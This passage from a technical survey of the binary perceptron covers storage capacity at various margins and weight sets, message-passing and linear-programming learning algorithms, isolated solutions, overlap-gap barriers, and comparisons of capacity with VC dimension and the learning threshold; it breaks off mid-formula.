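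*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) determined the leading behaviour of the capacity at both extremes of the margin. When $\kappa$ is very negative, each pattern rules out only a fraction $\Phi(\kappa)$ of the weight vectors and so multiplies the number of solutions by about $e^{-\Phi(\kappa)}$. The number of solutions reaches 1 at a load near $\ln2/\Phi(\kappa)$, which is about 513 patterns per weight at $\kappa=-3$. The paper proves this formula with first and second moments and no numerical assumption. It helps that solutions lean less in a common direction as the margin falls. The overlap of two typical solutions, when small, is approximately $\alpha\,(\varphi(\kappa)/\Psi(\kappa))^2$, which is about 0.01 at capacity for $\kappa=-3$.

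When $\kappa$ is large and positive, a short calculation gives the upper bound. For any weight vector, the scaled sums averaged over all patterns cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{M\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left|\sum_{\mu=1}^M g_i^\mu\right|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha}},$$

because the best choice of each weight is the sign of its column total. If every sum is at least $\kappa$, so is the average, and therefore $\alpha\le2/(\pi\kappa^2)$. At $\kappa=10$ this allows about 64 patterns for 10,000 weights. Li and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm finds solutions at loads that match this value to leading order, so the bound is tight for large margins.

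### Weights with other values

In 1990 Hanoch Gutfreund and Yaakov Stein applied the zero-entropy criterion to weights that take other sets of discrete values. The main change is that the average squared weight, $Q$, is no longer fixed at 1. At zero margin only the ratio $r=q/Q$ matters to the patterns, and the replica entropy becomes

$$\mathbb E\ln\sum_{w}\exp\!\left(\sqrt\psi\,z\,w-\frac{\psi(1-r)}{2}w^2\right)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}\;z\right),$$

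where the sum runs over the allowed values of one weight. With $w=\pm1$ it reduces to the earlier formula. The remaining equations are

$$Q=\mathbb E\langle w^2\rangle,\qquad q=\mathbb E\langle w\rangle^2,\qquad \psi=\frac{\alpha}{Q-q}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(X)}{\Psi(X)}\right)^2\right],$$

where the angle brackets average over $w$ with probabilities proportional to the exponential in the sum, and $X$ is the argument of $\Psi$ in the entropy.

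Solving these equations gives the following capacities. Only the value for weights of −1 and 1 appears to have a proof:

| Allowed weights | Counting bound | Predicted capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| −1, 1 | 1 | 0.833 (proved) |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.58 | 1.17 |

Each weight with $k$ values can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which gives the counting bounds. The first and last rows exclude the all-zero vector, whose weighted sums are all zero. Weights of 0 and 1 store less than weights of ±1, although both can carry up to one bit. With weights of 0 and 1, the total of a pattern's entries shifts the pattern's weighted sum by the same amount for all weight vectors with the same number of ones, and this shift is in the wrong direction for half of the patterns.

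As the number of evenly spaced weight levels grows, the capacity should approach 2, the value for real weights. For real weights, the logarithm of the solution volume falls to minus infinity only at load 2, so solutions on a finer grid of allowed weights disappear closer to that load.

### Two layers and several outputs

In a two-layer network, several perceptrons read the input and a further unit combines their outputs. Only the final output is fixed for each pattern, so the hidden units may take any combination of values that produces it. Kocher and Monasson (1992), in *On the capacity of neural networks with binary weights*, applied Gardner's method to the simplest network with two layers of adjustable binary weights. Like Krauth and Mézard, they took the capacity to be the point where the entropy vanishes, and obtained 0.92. They compared this prediction with exhaustive searches on small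 networks. Counting labelings gives an upper limit of one pattern per binary weight for any architecture with a single output.

A network with several outputs and no hidden layer is much simpler to analyze. Suppose that $L$ binary units receive the same $N$ inputs and each must reproduce its own random labels. The weights of one unit do not affect the others, so the task splits into $L$ ordinary storage problems. These problems are not independent because they share inputs, but Nakajima's argument does not require independence. If one unit fails with probability $p$, at least one of the $L$ units fails with probability between $p$ and $Lp$.

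For a fixed number of outputs $L$, $Lp$ tends to zero whenever the failure probability $p$ of a single unit does, so the capacity is still 0.8331 patterns per input. This is proved at zero margin for Gaussian and ±1 patterns. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs has 10,000 weights and can store about 833 patterns with 10 output bits each, or 0.833 bits per weight. If $L$ grows with $N$, $p$ has to shrink faster than $1/L$. Nakajima assumes that $p$ shrinks exponentially in $N$ below the threshold, in which case $L$ can grow as any power of $N$ without changing the capacity.

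## Finding weights that store the patterns

Below a load of 0.8331, solutions almost certainly exist, but finding one can be hard. Checking every weight vector takes time proportional to $2^N$. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm (one whose running time grows like a power of $N$) that worked for every pattern set would lead to fast algorithms for all other NP-complete problems. Random patterns are easier. With a million weights, practical methods can store about 740,000 random patterns, while the best weights could store about 833,000. No fast algorithm is known for finding solutions at loads between roughly 0.77 and 0.8331.

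### Learning by message passing

The most successful methods start by estimating the average of each weight over all solutions. Braunstein and Zecchina (2006), in *Learning by message passing in networks of discrete synapses*, did this with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes numbers back and forth between weights and patterns. Let $m_{i\to\mu}$ be the average of weight $i$ over the vectors that satisfy every pattern except $\mu$. At zero margin, the algorithm repeats

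$$m_{i\to\mu}=\tanh\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{\nu\neq\mu}g_i^\nu u_{\nu\to i}\Big),\qquad u_{\nu\to i}=F\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{k\neq i}g_k^\nu m_{k\to\nu}\Big),$$

where $F$ is the function from the TAP equations. Leaving one pattern or one weight out of each sum keeps a number from feeding back on itself, which is what the correction terms do in the TAP equations. The fixed points are the same. Simply iterating the TAP equations usually diverges, however, while belief propagation settles down. It also gives the solution entropy of a single pattern set, which falls to zero near load 0.833 when N is large.

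Setting each weight to the sign of its average still violates some patterns. One remedy, called decimation, fixes the most strongly biased weights and runs the algorithm again on the rest. Braunstein and Zecchina used a faster one, called reinforcement. Let $h_i$ be the total push of the patterns on weight $i$, so that the weight's average is $\tanh h_i$. At pass $t$, the algorithm adds the old value of $h_i$ to the new one with probability $1-\gamma_0^t$, where $\gamma_0$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The $h_i$ grow in magnitude until every average is close to +1 or −1, and the signs of the averages are then the candidate solution. The running time grows roughly like $1/(1-\gamma_0)$.

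In *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks*, Baldassi and Braunstein (2015) estimated the limit of this method at a load of about 0.74, from simulations with up to a million weights. The success curves that Braunstein and Zecchina plotted for 10,001 weights are based on 20 samples, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Baldassi and Braunstein's own algorithm is related to belief propagation but tracks the best weight vectors instead of averages. It stores about as many patterns but needs more passes as N grows.

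Much simpler rules do nearly as well. In *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007), each weight is the sign of a hidden variable. The rule changes the hidden variables when the unit gets a pattern wrong, as the classical perceptron algorithm does, and sometimes also when the unit barely gets a pattern right. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues compared four methods of this family and put their limits between 0.69 and 0.75. The running time of all four grows almost in proportion to the size of the input.

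### Loads with a guarantee

None of these methods has been proved to work. Algorithms with proofs reach lower loads: 0.005 for Kim and Roche's repaired majority vote, 0.1 for an algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou, and 0.327 for Jo and Lee's algorithm. Jo and Lee's algorithm is online, meaning that it sets the weights in order, choosing each one after seeing only the pattern entries for that weight and the earlier ones.

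Each new weight adds a random vector to the M scaled sums, and an online algorithm chooses only the sign of that vector. This choice can shift the sums on average by a vector of length at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, and all M patterns have to share the shift. In the limit of large N, each pattern's sum moves like a Brownian motion with a drift $u_t$ that the algorithm controls, and the mean of $u_t^2$ over the patterns is at most $2/(\pi\alpha)$. A constant drift, as in the plain majority rule, leaves some patterns' sums below zero, so the algorithm has to give more drift to the patterns that are lagging.

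Let $E_\star$ be the smallest budget that brings every sum to zero or above by the end. Jo and Lee proved that the online threshold is exactly $2/(\pi E_\star)$. A computer-assisted proof puts $E_\star$ between 1.736 and 1.944, so the threshold lies between 0.327 and 0.367. No online algorithm can succeed reliably above 0.367, however long it runs.

An online version of Braunstein and Zecchina's method reaches a load of about 0.5. This does not contradict Jo and Lee, because the online version receives the patterns one at a time and can keep changing every weight until the end.

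Linear programming escapes the online limit because it uses all the patterns before fixing any weight. Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, analysed the following procedure:

1. Let every weight take any value between −1 and 1, and require each pattern's scaled sum to reach a positive margin.
2. Pick a random direction and find the allowed point that lies furthest along it. Many of its coordinates are exactly +1 or −1.
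3. Fix those weights, lower the margin a little and repeat with a new direction.
4. After a set number of rounds, round the remaining weights with a random walk, which uses up the spare margin.

Lowering the margin gives the free weights room to move. In an example at load 0.40, the margin falls from 0.60 to 0.30 to 0.03. Zhang and Li proved that a deterministic recursion gives the fraction of weights fixed in each round. The algorithm succeeds if one inequality holds, which compares the spare margin with the loss from rounding. They checked numerically that it holds at load 0.60. A rigorous evaluation, like Shmalo's for the capacity, would prove that the algorithm succeeds at that load.

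| Load at zero margin | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Majority vote with repairs | Proved |
| 0.1 | One linear program and a random walk | Proved |
| 0.327 | One weight at a time | Proved |
| 0.5 | Message passing, one pattern at a time | Simulation |
| 0.60 | Repeated linear programs | Numerical evaluation of a proved criterion |
| 0.69–0.75 | Message passing and simplified rules | Simulation |

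The gap between the capacity and the pattern density up to which algorithms can find weights depends on the margin $\kappa$. Jo and Lee showed that for large positive margins the threshold for online algorithms matches the capacity to leading order. For very negative margins the capacity is larger than the online threshold by a factor of order $\kappa^2$.

### Why a typical solution has no neighbours

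It is surprising that any of these methods work, because nearly all solutions are isolated. Krauth and Mézard's frozen replica solution already suggested this, since each of its clusters holds too few solutions to contribute any entropy. Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima later used the replica method to count the solutions at each distance from a typical one, and concluded that no other solution differs from it in less than some fixed fraction of the weights.

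A rough argument shows why solutions are isolated. Take 10,000 weights and 4,000 patterns with ±1 entries, and suppose that a solution's unscaled sums are distributed like normal variables conditioned to be non-negative. About 63 of these sums are then exactly zero. Reversing one weight changes every sum by 2, up or down, so each of the 63 patterns fails with probability ½. The probability that none of them fails is $2^{-63}$, or about $10^{-19}$, so it is very unlikely that reversing any one of the 10,000 weights gives another solution.

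Reversing $k$ weights of a solution puts about $\sqrt{kN}$ patterns at risk of being misclassified, so the result is still a solution with probability about $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$ for some constant $c$. Until $k$ reaches a fixed fraction of $N$, there are too few ways to choose the $k$ weights to offset this small probability, as in Ding and Sun's estimate for pairs of nearly identical solutions.

Turning this into a proof is hard because the argument first fixes a weight vector and then draws patterns that the vector satisfies. This favours pattern sets with many solutions, which are exponentially rare in the ordinary binary perceptron. Gong and Li avoided this problem in October 2026. Let $Z$ be the number of solutions. The average fraction of solutions that have a close neighbour is at most the sum, over all pairs of nearby vectors $w$ and $v$, of the average of $1/Z$ restricted to pattern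 sets that both vectors satisfy. The factor $1/Z$ makes this sum difficult to handle because $Z$ depends on the same patterns that determine whether $w$ and $v$ are solutions.

Gong and Li replaced the number of patterns M by a Poisson variable with mean M. Each pattern accepts some set of weight vectors, and with a Poisson number of patterns, the counts of patterns that accept exactly each set are independent. (With M fixed, the counts would have to add up to M.) Suppose that $w$ is a solution. An extra pattern that accepts $w$ can only raise $1/Z$, and it can only turn $v$ from a solution into a non-solution. Because the counts are independent, the FKG inequality then shows that $1/Z$ and the event that $v$ is a solution are negatively correlated. Given that $w$ is a solution, the expectation of $1/Z$ times the indicator of this event is therefore at most the product of the expectation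 of $1/Z$ and the probability of the event. Since $1/Z$ summed over all solutions is at most 1, the number of solutions drops out of the bound.

What remains, after going back to exactly M patterns, is

$$3\sqrt M\;\max_w\sum_{v}e^{-M\Delta(w,v)/2},$$

where the sum runs over the vectors $v$ near $w$ and $\Delta(w,v)$ is the probability that a random pattern accepts exactly one of the two. For Gaussian patterns at zero margin, $\Delta$ is about $0.64\sqrt{k/N}$ when the vectors differ in $k$ weights. At load 0.833 the bound then rules out neighbours up to about 0.1% of the weights, and at load 0.1 up to about six weights in a million. The real distances may be much larger.

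The theorem holds for every positive load, every margin, and any patterns whose entries are drawn independently from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions are isolated. However, there are exponentially many solutions, so the remaining fraction can still contain a very large number of them.

### Rare regions full of solutions

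The capacity curve gives a reason to expect that some solutions have many others nearby. For small margins the predicted capacity falls by about 1.08 per unit of margin, so at load 0.72 there should still be solutions with margin 0.1. With a million weights and ±1 patterns, such a solution has an unscaled sum of at least 100 on every pattern. Reversing any 50 weights lowers each sum by at most 100, so the result is still a solution at zero margin, and there are more than $10^{235}$ ways to choose those 50 weights.

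Baldassi and colleagues looked for regions that are much wider than this. For a solution $w$, let $\mathcal N(w,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from $w$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. They gave each solution a probability proportional to $\mathcal N(w,d)^y$. At $y=0$ all solutions count equally, so isolated ones dominate. Raising $y$ favours solutions with many others at distance $d$. They raised $y$ until the calculated number of such solutions fell to about one, and then computed the *local entropy*, which is $\frac1N\ln\mathcal N(w,d)$.

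At every load below 0.833, the local entropy was positive at small distances. Close to $d=0$ it was almost the same as with no patterns, so nearly every vector in the core of a dense region is a solution. Up to a load of about 0.77, the local entropy rose steadily with distance until it reached the entropy of typical solutions. Above that load, the curve broke up. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the dense cores sit inside one huge connected structure below 0.77 and are cut off from one another above it.

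The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which fails in parts of the range above 0.77. The evidence from simulations is stronger. At load 0.4, with 1,001 weights, Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution found by one of the simple learning rules and walked at random through neighbouring solutions. They reached solutions that differed from the first in a fixed fraction of the weights. A walk from a typical solution could not have started, because a typical solution has no neighbouring solutions.

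They also turned the idea into a Monte Carlo search for higher local entropy rather than fewer errors. It found solutions up to a load of at least 0.65 in nearly linear time, while the running time of ordinary simulated annealing grew exponentially.

Part of this picture has been proved for the symmetric binary perceptron. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, recount that Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at small loads a connected cluster of solutions spans nearly the whole cube, and that a majority algorithm in the style of Kim and Roche finds it. Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, adds that Abbe, Li and Sly found clusters spanning a fixed fraction of the cube at every load below the capacity. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, used a statistical-physics calculation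 to study solutions joined by paths in the symmetric model, and found that they exist only below a critical load, which Barbier takes as the limit of easy training.

### Can an algorithm find an isolated solution?

If algorithms succeed by finding dense regions, they should miss the isolated solutions. Gong and colleagues proved a version of this for *stable* algorithms, which change only a small fraction of the output weights when the patterns change very slightly.

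Suppose that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability $S$. If the patterns change slightly, the output barely moves, so with probability about $S$ a small ball around the old output contains exactly one solution for the new patterns. Gong and colleagues split the ball into two parts so that the product of their probabilities of containing a solution is at least $2S^2/9$. Nearby vectors tend to satisfy the same patterns, so by Pitt's correlation inequality both parts contain a solution with probability at least $2S^2/9$. But the ball contains two or more solutions with probability at most about $1-S$. So $2S^2/9\le1-S$, and $S$ is at most about 0.842.

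This does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds an isolated solution 80% of the time. Gong and colleagues partly ruled this out by showing that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability tending to 1, its chance of finding an isolated one tends to 0. The stable class includes polynomials in the pattern entries of degree up to nearly N, which is evidence that any method that reliably finds isolated solutions needs exponential time.

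Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for online algorithms, showing that their probability of finding an isolated solution tends to 0 at every load. Once all but the last few weights are fixed, at most one way of completing them can give an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together to be isolated. To find it, the algorithm must set every remaining weight correctly. Because the remaining columns of pattern entries are interchangeable, Li and Schoenbach can compare the algorithm with one that sets each remaining weight as if its column came next. This second algorithm rarely arrives at a unique completion.

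A shorter argument for Jo and Lee's own algorithm is that its solutions have a positive spare margin, so reversing any one weight gives another solution.

These theorems describe which solutions an algorithm can find. They don't give a load above which it finds none.

### Overlap gaps

For that we need a different kind of obstruction. An *overlap gap* is a range of overlaps that no two solutions can have. In the symmetric binary perceptron we can locate one by counting pairs. Let $\rho$ be the overlap, $p(\rho)$ the probability that a pattern accepts both vectors, and $\mathcal H(\rho)$ the entropy of a ±1 variable with mean $\rho$. On average there are no pairs with overlap $\rho$ once

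$$\ln2+\mathcal H(\rho)+\alpha\ln p(\rho)<0 .$$

At $\kappa=1$, this happens at the capacity, 1.816, when $\rho$ is 0 or 1. It happens at lower loads for $\rho$ in between, such as about 1.7 near $\rho=0.97$.

No stable algorithm can reliably find solutions at a load above 1.7. If one did, we could run it on one set of patterns, then replace that set bit by bit with an independent one, running the algorithm again at each step. The overlap between the first output and the current one would start at 1 and end near 0. Since each step changes the output only slightly, the overlap would have to pass through 0.97, but no pair of solutions has that overlap. The pairs here solve slightly different pattern sets, which makes them even rarer than pairs that solve the same set.

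The bound falls as the groups of solutions get larger. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu, in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, obtained 1.71 from pairs and 1.667 from triples whose overlaps are all nearly equal. Stojnic (2026), in *Ultrametric OGP*, arranged the solutions in a tree, as in Parisi's replica symmetry breaking scheme, and obtained 1.658 with one level of branching and 1.622 with two.

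When $\kappa$ is small, the capacity is about $1/\log_2(1/\kappa)$, but the best algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, works only up to a load of order $\kappa^2$. Gamarnik et al. showed that an overlap gap starts at a load of order $\kappa^2\log_2(1/\kappa)$. At $\kappa=0.01$ the capacity is 0.14. Ignoring constants, the algorithm works up to a load of about 0.0001 and the overlap gap starts at about 0.0007.

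For the ordinary binary perceptron, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found the exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*. The output of such an algorithm changes by at most a constant, independent of N, times the change in the patterns. This class includes gradient methods and AMP. The theorem characterizes the distributions of pattern sums these algorithms can produce, using a controlled random process with a limited budget, much like Jo and Lee's. One half of the proof rules out branching trees of solutions, and the other constructs an AMP algorithm that reaches the limit. Nobody has yet computed the limit's numerical value at zero margin. Because the theorem concerns the distribution of the sums, a small fraction of the patterns may still fail.

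In the symmetric model, overlap-gap arguments also rule out online algorithms above certain loads, even though an online algorithm need not be stable. But these arguments do not cover every fast algorithm. Systems of linear equations modulo 2 have the gap, as do some shortest-path problems, yet fast algorithms solve both, with Gaussian elimination handling the linear systems. Linear programming falls outside the Lipschitz class because its solution can jump from one corner of the feasible region to another when the patterns change slightly.

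### Hardness at every load

In *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) studied a unit designed to be hard to train. Its output flips between −1 and +1 each time the scaled sum crosses a multiple of a small width $\delta$. As $\delta$ tends to 0, solutions exist at every load up to 1, but there is an overlap gap at every positive load.

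A rough count explains both facts. If the stripes are very narrow, a small change in the weights moves the sum across many of them, so two different weight vectors give outputs that look like independent coin flips. Each of the $2^N$ vectors satisfies all $M$ patterns with probability $2^{-M}$, which gives a capacity of 1. There are only slightly more than $2^N$ groups of $m$ vectors that agree on nearly every weight, and each group satisfies all the patterns with probability $2^{-mM}$. On average, no such group satisfies them all once the load is a little above $1/m$, and this load can be made arbitrarily small by increasing $m$.

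There is also evidence of a limit on all fast algorithms for the symmetric binary perceptron, not just stable ones. Benedetti and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that connects the model to lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. If approximating the shortest vector of a lattice is hard in the worst case, then no fast algorithm can beat Bansal and Spencer's $\kappa^2$ by more than a power of $\log(1/\kappa)$. That hardness assumption is unproved. The result concerns how the load scales for small $\kappa$, so it does not give a threshold at $\kappa=1$, and it does not cover the ordinary binary perceptron.

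### Estimates of the limit

Researchers have used several non-rigorous calculations to predict the load at which fast algorithms stop working. For the ordinary binary perceptron, Stojnic (2025) extended the min–max comparison he had used for the capacity of real weights by adding further levels of random variables. The second level gives the capacity, 0.8331. At higher levels, the best parameters no longer follow the decreasing order of the standard theory. Stojnic dropped the requirement that they do, and the estimate fell to 0.7764 at the fifth level, with successive levels differing by only about 0.001.

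Stojnic interprets these values as converging to the algorithmic threshold. No one has proved this or derived it by analyzing an algorithm. The evidence is that their limit agrees with the load of 0.77 to 0.78 at which the dense regions appear to break up, and that the best known algorithms stop working at slightly lower loads, 0.75 to 0.77. The two calculations could be wrong in the same way, since both describe sets of solutions rather than how an algorithm searches for them.

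The symmetric model is a better test because there are rigorous bounds to compare with. Stojnic (2026), in *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron*, made the same calculation at $\kappa=1$:

| Load at κ = 1 | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.816 | Capacity | Proved |
| 1.71 | Gap for pairs | Upper bound for stable algorithms |
| 1.667 | Gap for triples | Upper bound for stable algorithms |
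| 1.658 and 1.622 | Gaps for trees with one and two levels | Upper bounds on where the gap starts |
| 1.602 | Stojnic's seventh level | Conjectured estimate |
| 1.58 | Break-up of dense regions | Replica calculation |

The third and fourth levels of the calculation give 1.6576 and 1.6218, which nearly equal the bounds from trees with one and two levels. Stojnic conjectures that the two sequences have the same limit, between 1.59 and 1.60. The later paper gives the seventh-level value as 1.6093 instead of 1.6021, so the third decimal place is uncertain. An algorithm that found solutions at load 1.65 for large N would refute the conjecture, and so would one that worked at load 0.80 in the ordinary binary perceptron. Neither would contradict any theorem proved so far, provided that the algorithm was neither online nor stable.

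## What the capacity says about memorisation

A binary perceptron with 10,000 weights can store about 8,331 random labels (the outputs it must produce). Its weights take up 10,000 bits, so it stores 0.833 labels per bit. A perceptron with 10,000 real weights can store 20,000 labels, 2.4 times as many, but at 32 bits per weight it uses 320,000 bits and stores only 0.0625 labels per bit.

### How many bits a real weight needs

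Thirty-two bits per weight is more than the task requires. The argument behind the 0.847 bound gives the minimum, because it works for any list of weight vectors fixed before the patterns are drawn. With $b$ bits per weight, the list has at most $2^{bN}$ entries. If we leave out rare sets of Gaussian patterns, at most about $2^{bN}e^{N\mathcal F}$ entries are solutions on average, where $\mathcal F$ is the replica formula for real weights. The list therefore almost never contains a solution unless $b$ is at least $-\mathcal F/\ln 2$.

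Solving the formula at a few loads gives:

| Load | Fewest bits per weight | Labels per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 1.45 | 2.15 | 0.67 |
| 1.81 | 3.66 | 0.49 |
| 2 | unlimited | 0 |

A slightly longer list, drawn at random, almost certainly contains a solution, so no choice of list can improve on these figures. At one bit per weight the limit is 0.847, and the corners of the cube reach 0.833, which is within 2% of it.

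The last few labels take many bits to store because the solution region shrinks to a point as the load approaches 2. With 10,000 weights, storing 18,100 labels takes at least 36,600 bits, or about 4,600 bytes.

The extra memory can be used for more one-bit weights only if the patterns have more entries, because a single unit has one weight per input. The 40,000 bytes in the example would hold 320,000 one-bit weights, enough for about 266,600 labels, but the patterns would need 320,000 entries.

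In larger networks, the number of labels memorised per real-valued weight can grow without limit. *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation* (2023) summarises known bounds for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks need about $\sqrt n$ weights to memorise n labels, up to logarithmic factors. A million labels would then need roughly 1,000 weights, with at least 1,000 bits each on average, since the labels are a million random bits. The construction in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) stores the labels of a block of inputs as the binary digits of a single integer, and later layers extract the digits for a given input.

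### Capacity, VC dimension and the learning threshold

The capacity concerns random labels on typical inputs. Two other quantities are often confused with it.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs that the unit can *shatter*, meaning that it can produce every possible labeling of them. It is a best case over inputs, because we can choose the set. It appears in worst-case guarantees about how well a classifier generalises from its training data.

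If input entries can be any real numbers, the VC dimension of the binary perceptron is N. All $2^N$ labelings are possible for N inputs that each have a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, because each weight determines the label of one input. The perceptron with real weights also has VC dimension N, although its capacity is 2N.

For inputs of ±1, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest shattered set, varies irregularly with N. In *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron*, Mertens constructed a shattered set of (N+3)/2 inputs for every odd N. For N = 3 the set is (−1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, −1), and each of the eight weight vectors produces a different one of the eight labelings. He then searched for larger sets by computer. A complete search takes time of order $2^{N^2}$, and took 6.5 hours for N = 9. For larger N, he and Andreas Engel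 searched only among nearly orthogonal inputs, so those results are lower bounds.

| Weights N | Largest shattered set of ±1 inputs | (N+3)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 15 | at least 13 | 9 |
| 23 | at least 17 | 13 |
| 31 | at least 24 | 17 |

At N = 7, each of the 128 weight vectors produces a different one of the 128 labelings, so the unit stores one bit per weight on those seven inputs. In *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, Mertens and Engel (1996) tested small units on growing sets of random ±1 inputs and found that some labeling became impossible at only about N/2 inputs. If this holds for large N, a unit with 10,000 weights can produce every labeling of a typical set of up to about 5,000 random inputs, almost every labeling up to 8,331, and almost none beyond that.

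The *learning threshold* concerns labels that follow a rule. A hidden binary perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second perceptron with the same architecture, the student, has to find weights that reproduce the labels. The teacher's weights are always a solution, and the threshold is the number of examples needed to make them the only one.

Determining the teacher's weights takes at least N one-bit labels, because the weights contain N random bits. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the replica formula for this problem and quoted a threshold of 1.249 examples per weight. Evaluating the formula gives 1.245, which is also the value in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). At the threshold, the labels provide N bits of information about the weights, or about 0.80 bits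 each. Just below the threshold, a typical solution has an overlap of about 0.69 with the teacher and misclassifies roughly a quarter of new inputs. The error drops to zero just above the threshold.

The learning threshold is higher than the capacity because drawing a teacher first plants a solution, which makes a pattern set more likely in proportion to its number of solutions. This also explains the transition that Obuchi and Kabashima found for random labels at the same load, 1.245. Above that load, the few random problems that can still be solved typically have a single solution.

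| Quantity | Question | Binary weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How many random labels fit typical inputs? | 0.833N | 2N |
| VC dimension | On how many well-chosen inputs is every labeling possible? | N for real inputs, between (N+3)/2 and N for ±1 inputs | N |
| Learning threshold | How many examples determine a hidden rule? | 1.245N | None: the error falls smoothly |

A fast algorithm may need more examples than the threshold number. Barbier and colleagues found that approximate message passing recovers the teacher only above 1.493 examples per weight, and they tend to think no efficient algorithm does better.

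At loads between 0.833 and 1.245, exponentially many weight vectors fit a teacher's labels, but none fit random labels. A perfect fit to 10,000 examples with 10,000 binary weights is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not random. With only 5,000 examples, a perfect fit would not be evidence of this, because the same number of weights could also fit random labels.

### Patterns that are not random

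Labels carry less information when one class is rarer than the other. If a tenth of the labels are +1, each label carries 0.47 bits, and the counting bound rises from 1 to 2.13 labels per binary weight. If a hundredth are +1, the bound rises to 12.4. A unit could then store many more patterns without storing more information.

Correlations between inputs can lower the capacity. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 entries but all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. By Cover's count, real weights can then store only about 200 random labels, not 20,000. The calculation by Rotondo and colleagues for pairs of inputs shows that the effect can also depend on how the labels relate to the correlations.

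In an associative memory, each stored pattern may activate only a fraction f of the neurons. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) analysed a Hebbian rule whose couplings are reduced to two values. This reduction lowered the capacity by a factor of only about 1.5 at every f, compared with continuous couplings. As f tends to zero, one version of the rule approaches the best capacity that any binary couplings can reach, but very slowly, with a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/f)}$, which is 0.47 at f = 0.01 and 0.27 at f = $10^{-6}$.

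Choosing which inputs to use also stores information. Suppose a unit with real weights may use only a fraction $\rho$ of its N inputs. If we pick them at random, Cover's result gives a capacity of $2\rho N$. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima, 2025) calculates the capacity for the best subset instead, using the replica method to count the subsets that can separate the patterns. Below $2\rho N$ patterns, nearly every subset works. Above it, a typical subset fails, but exponentially many others still work, and the best-subset capacity is reached when their entropy falls to zero.

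A counting argument bounds how much we can gain by choosing which inputs to use. For $\rho=0.1$, where the classifier uses a tenth of the inputs, the average number of subsets that separate the patterns tends to zero once the load exceeds about 0.93 patterns per available input. With 10,000 inputs, a random choice of 1,000 can separate 2,000 random patterns, and the best choice can separate at most about 9,300.

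The exact capacity is still unknown. The calculation by Xu and colleagues assumes replica symmetry, but their stability test shows that this symmetry is broken above $2\rho$. They also ran a greedy algorithm that adds one input at a time, with N = 64, 128 and 256 and 1,000 trials at each size. It separated more than $2\rho N$ patterns, but fewer than predicted.

Choosing which inputs to use can itself help fit random labels, so a test for chance has to account for that choice. A researcher who picks the 1,000 most useful measurements out of 10,000 and then separates 3,000 cases perfectly has not ruled out chance, even though 3,000 is above the standard limit of 2,000 for 1,000 inputs. A unit with weights of 0 and 1 is an extreme example of the same effect. It can only select inputs and add them up, yet its predicted capacity is 0.59 labels per input.

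### Networks with many units

The capacity of 0.833 does not carry over to networks of binary perceptrons. Mertens and Engel also studied networks of three binary perceptrons that each read a separate third of the inputs. The replica prediction is 0.92 labels per weight if the output is the majority of the three signs, and 1, the counting bound, if it is their product. Their exhaustive searches on small networks agreed with both values.

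For deep networks with real weights, the proofs give only the order of magnitude of the capacity. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that a network with n input coordinates and one hidden layer of m threshold units can memorise about nm labels. Each hidden unit can handle its own batch of n examples, because a hyperplane through n examples in general position contains none of the others. He asked whether deeper threshold networks could also memorise a number of labels proportional to their number of connections.

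Vershynin (2020), in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, proved that they can, up to logarithmic factors. K labels can be memorised if the number W of connections beyond the first two layers of weights satisfies

$$W\ge C\,K\log^5K$$

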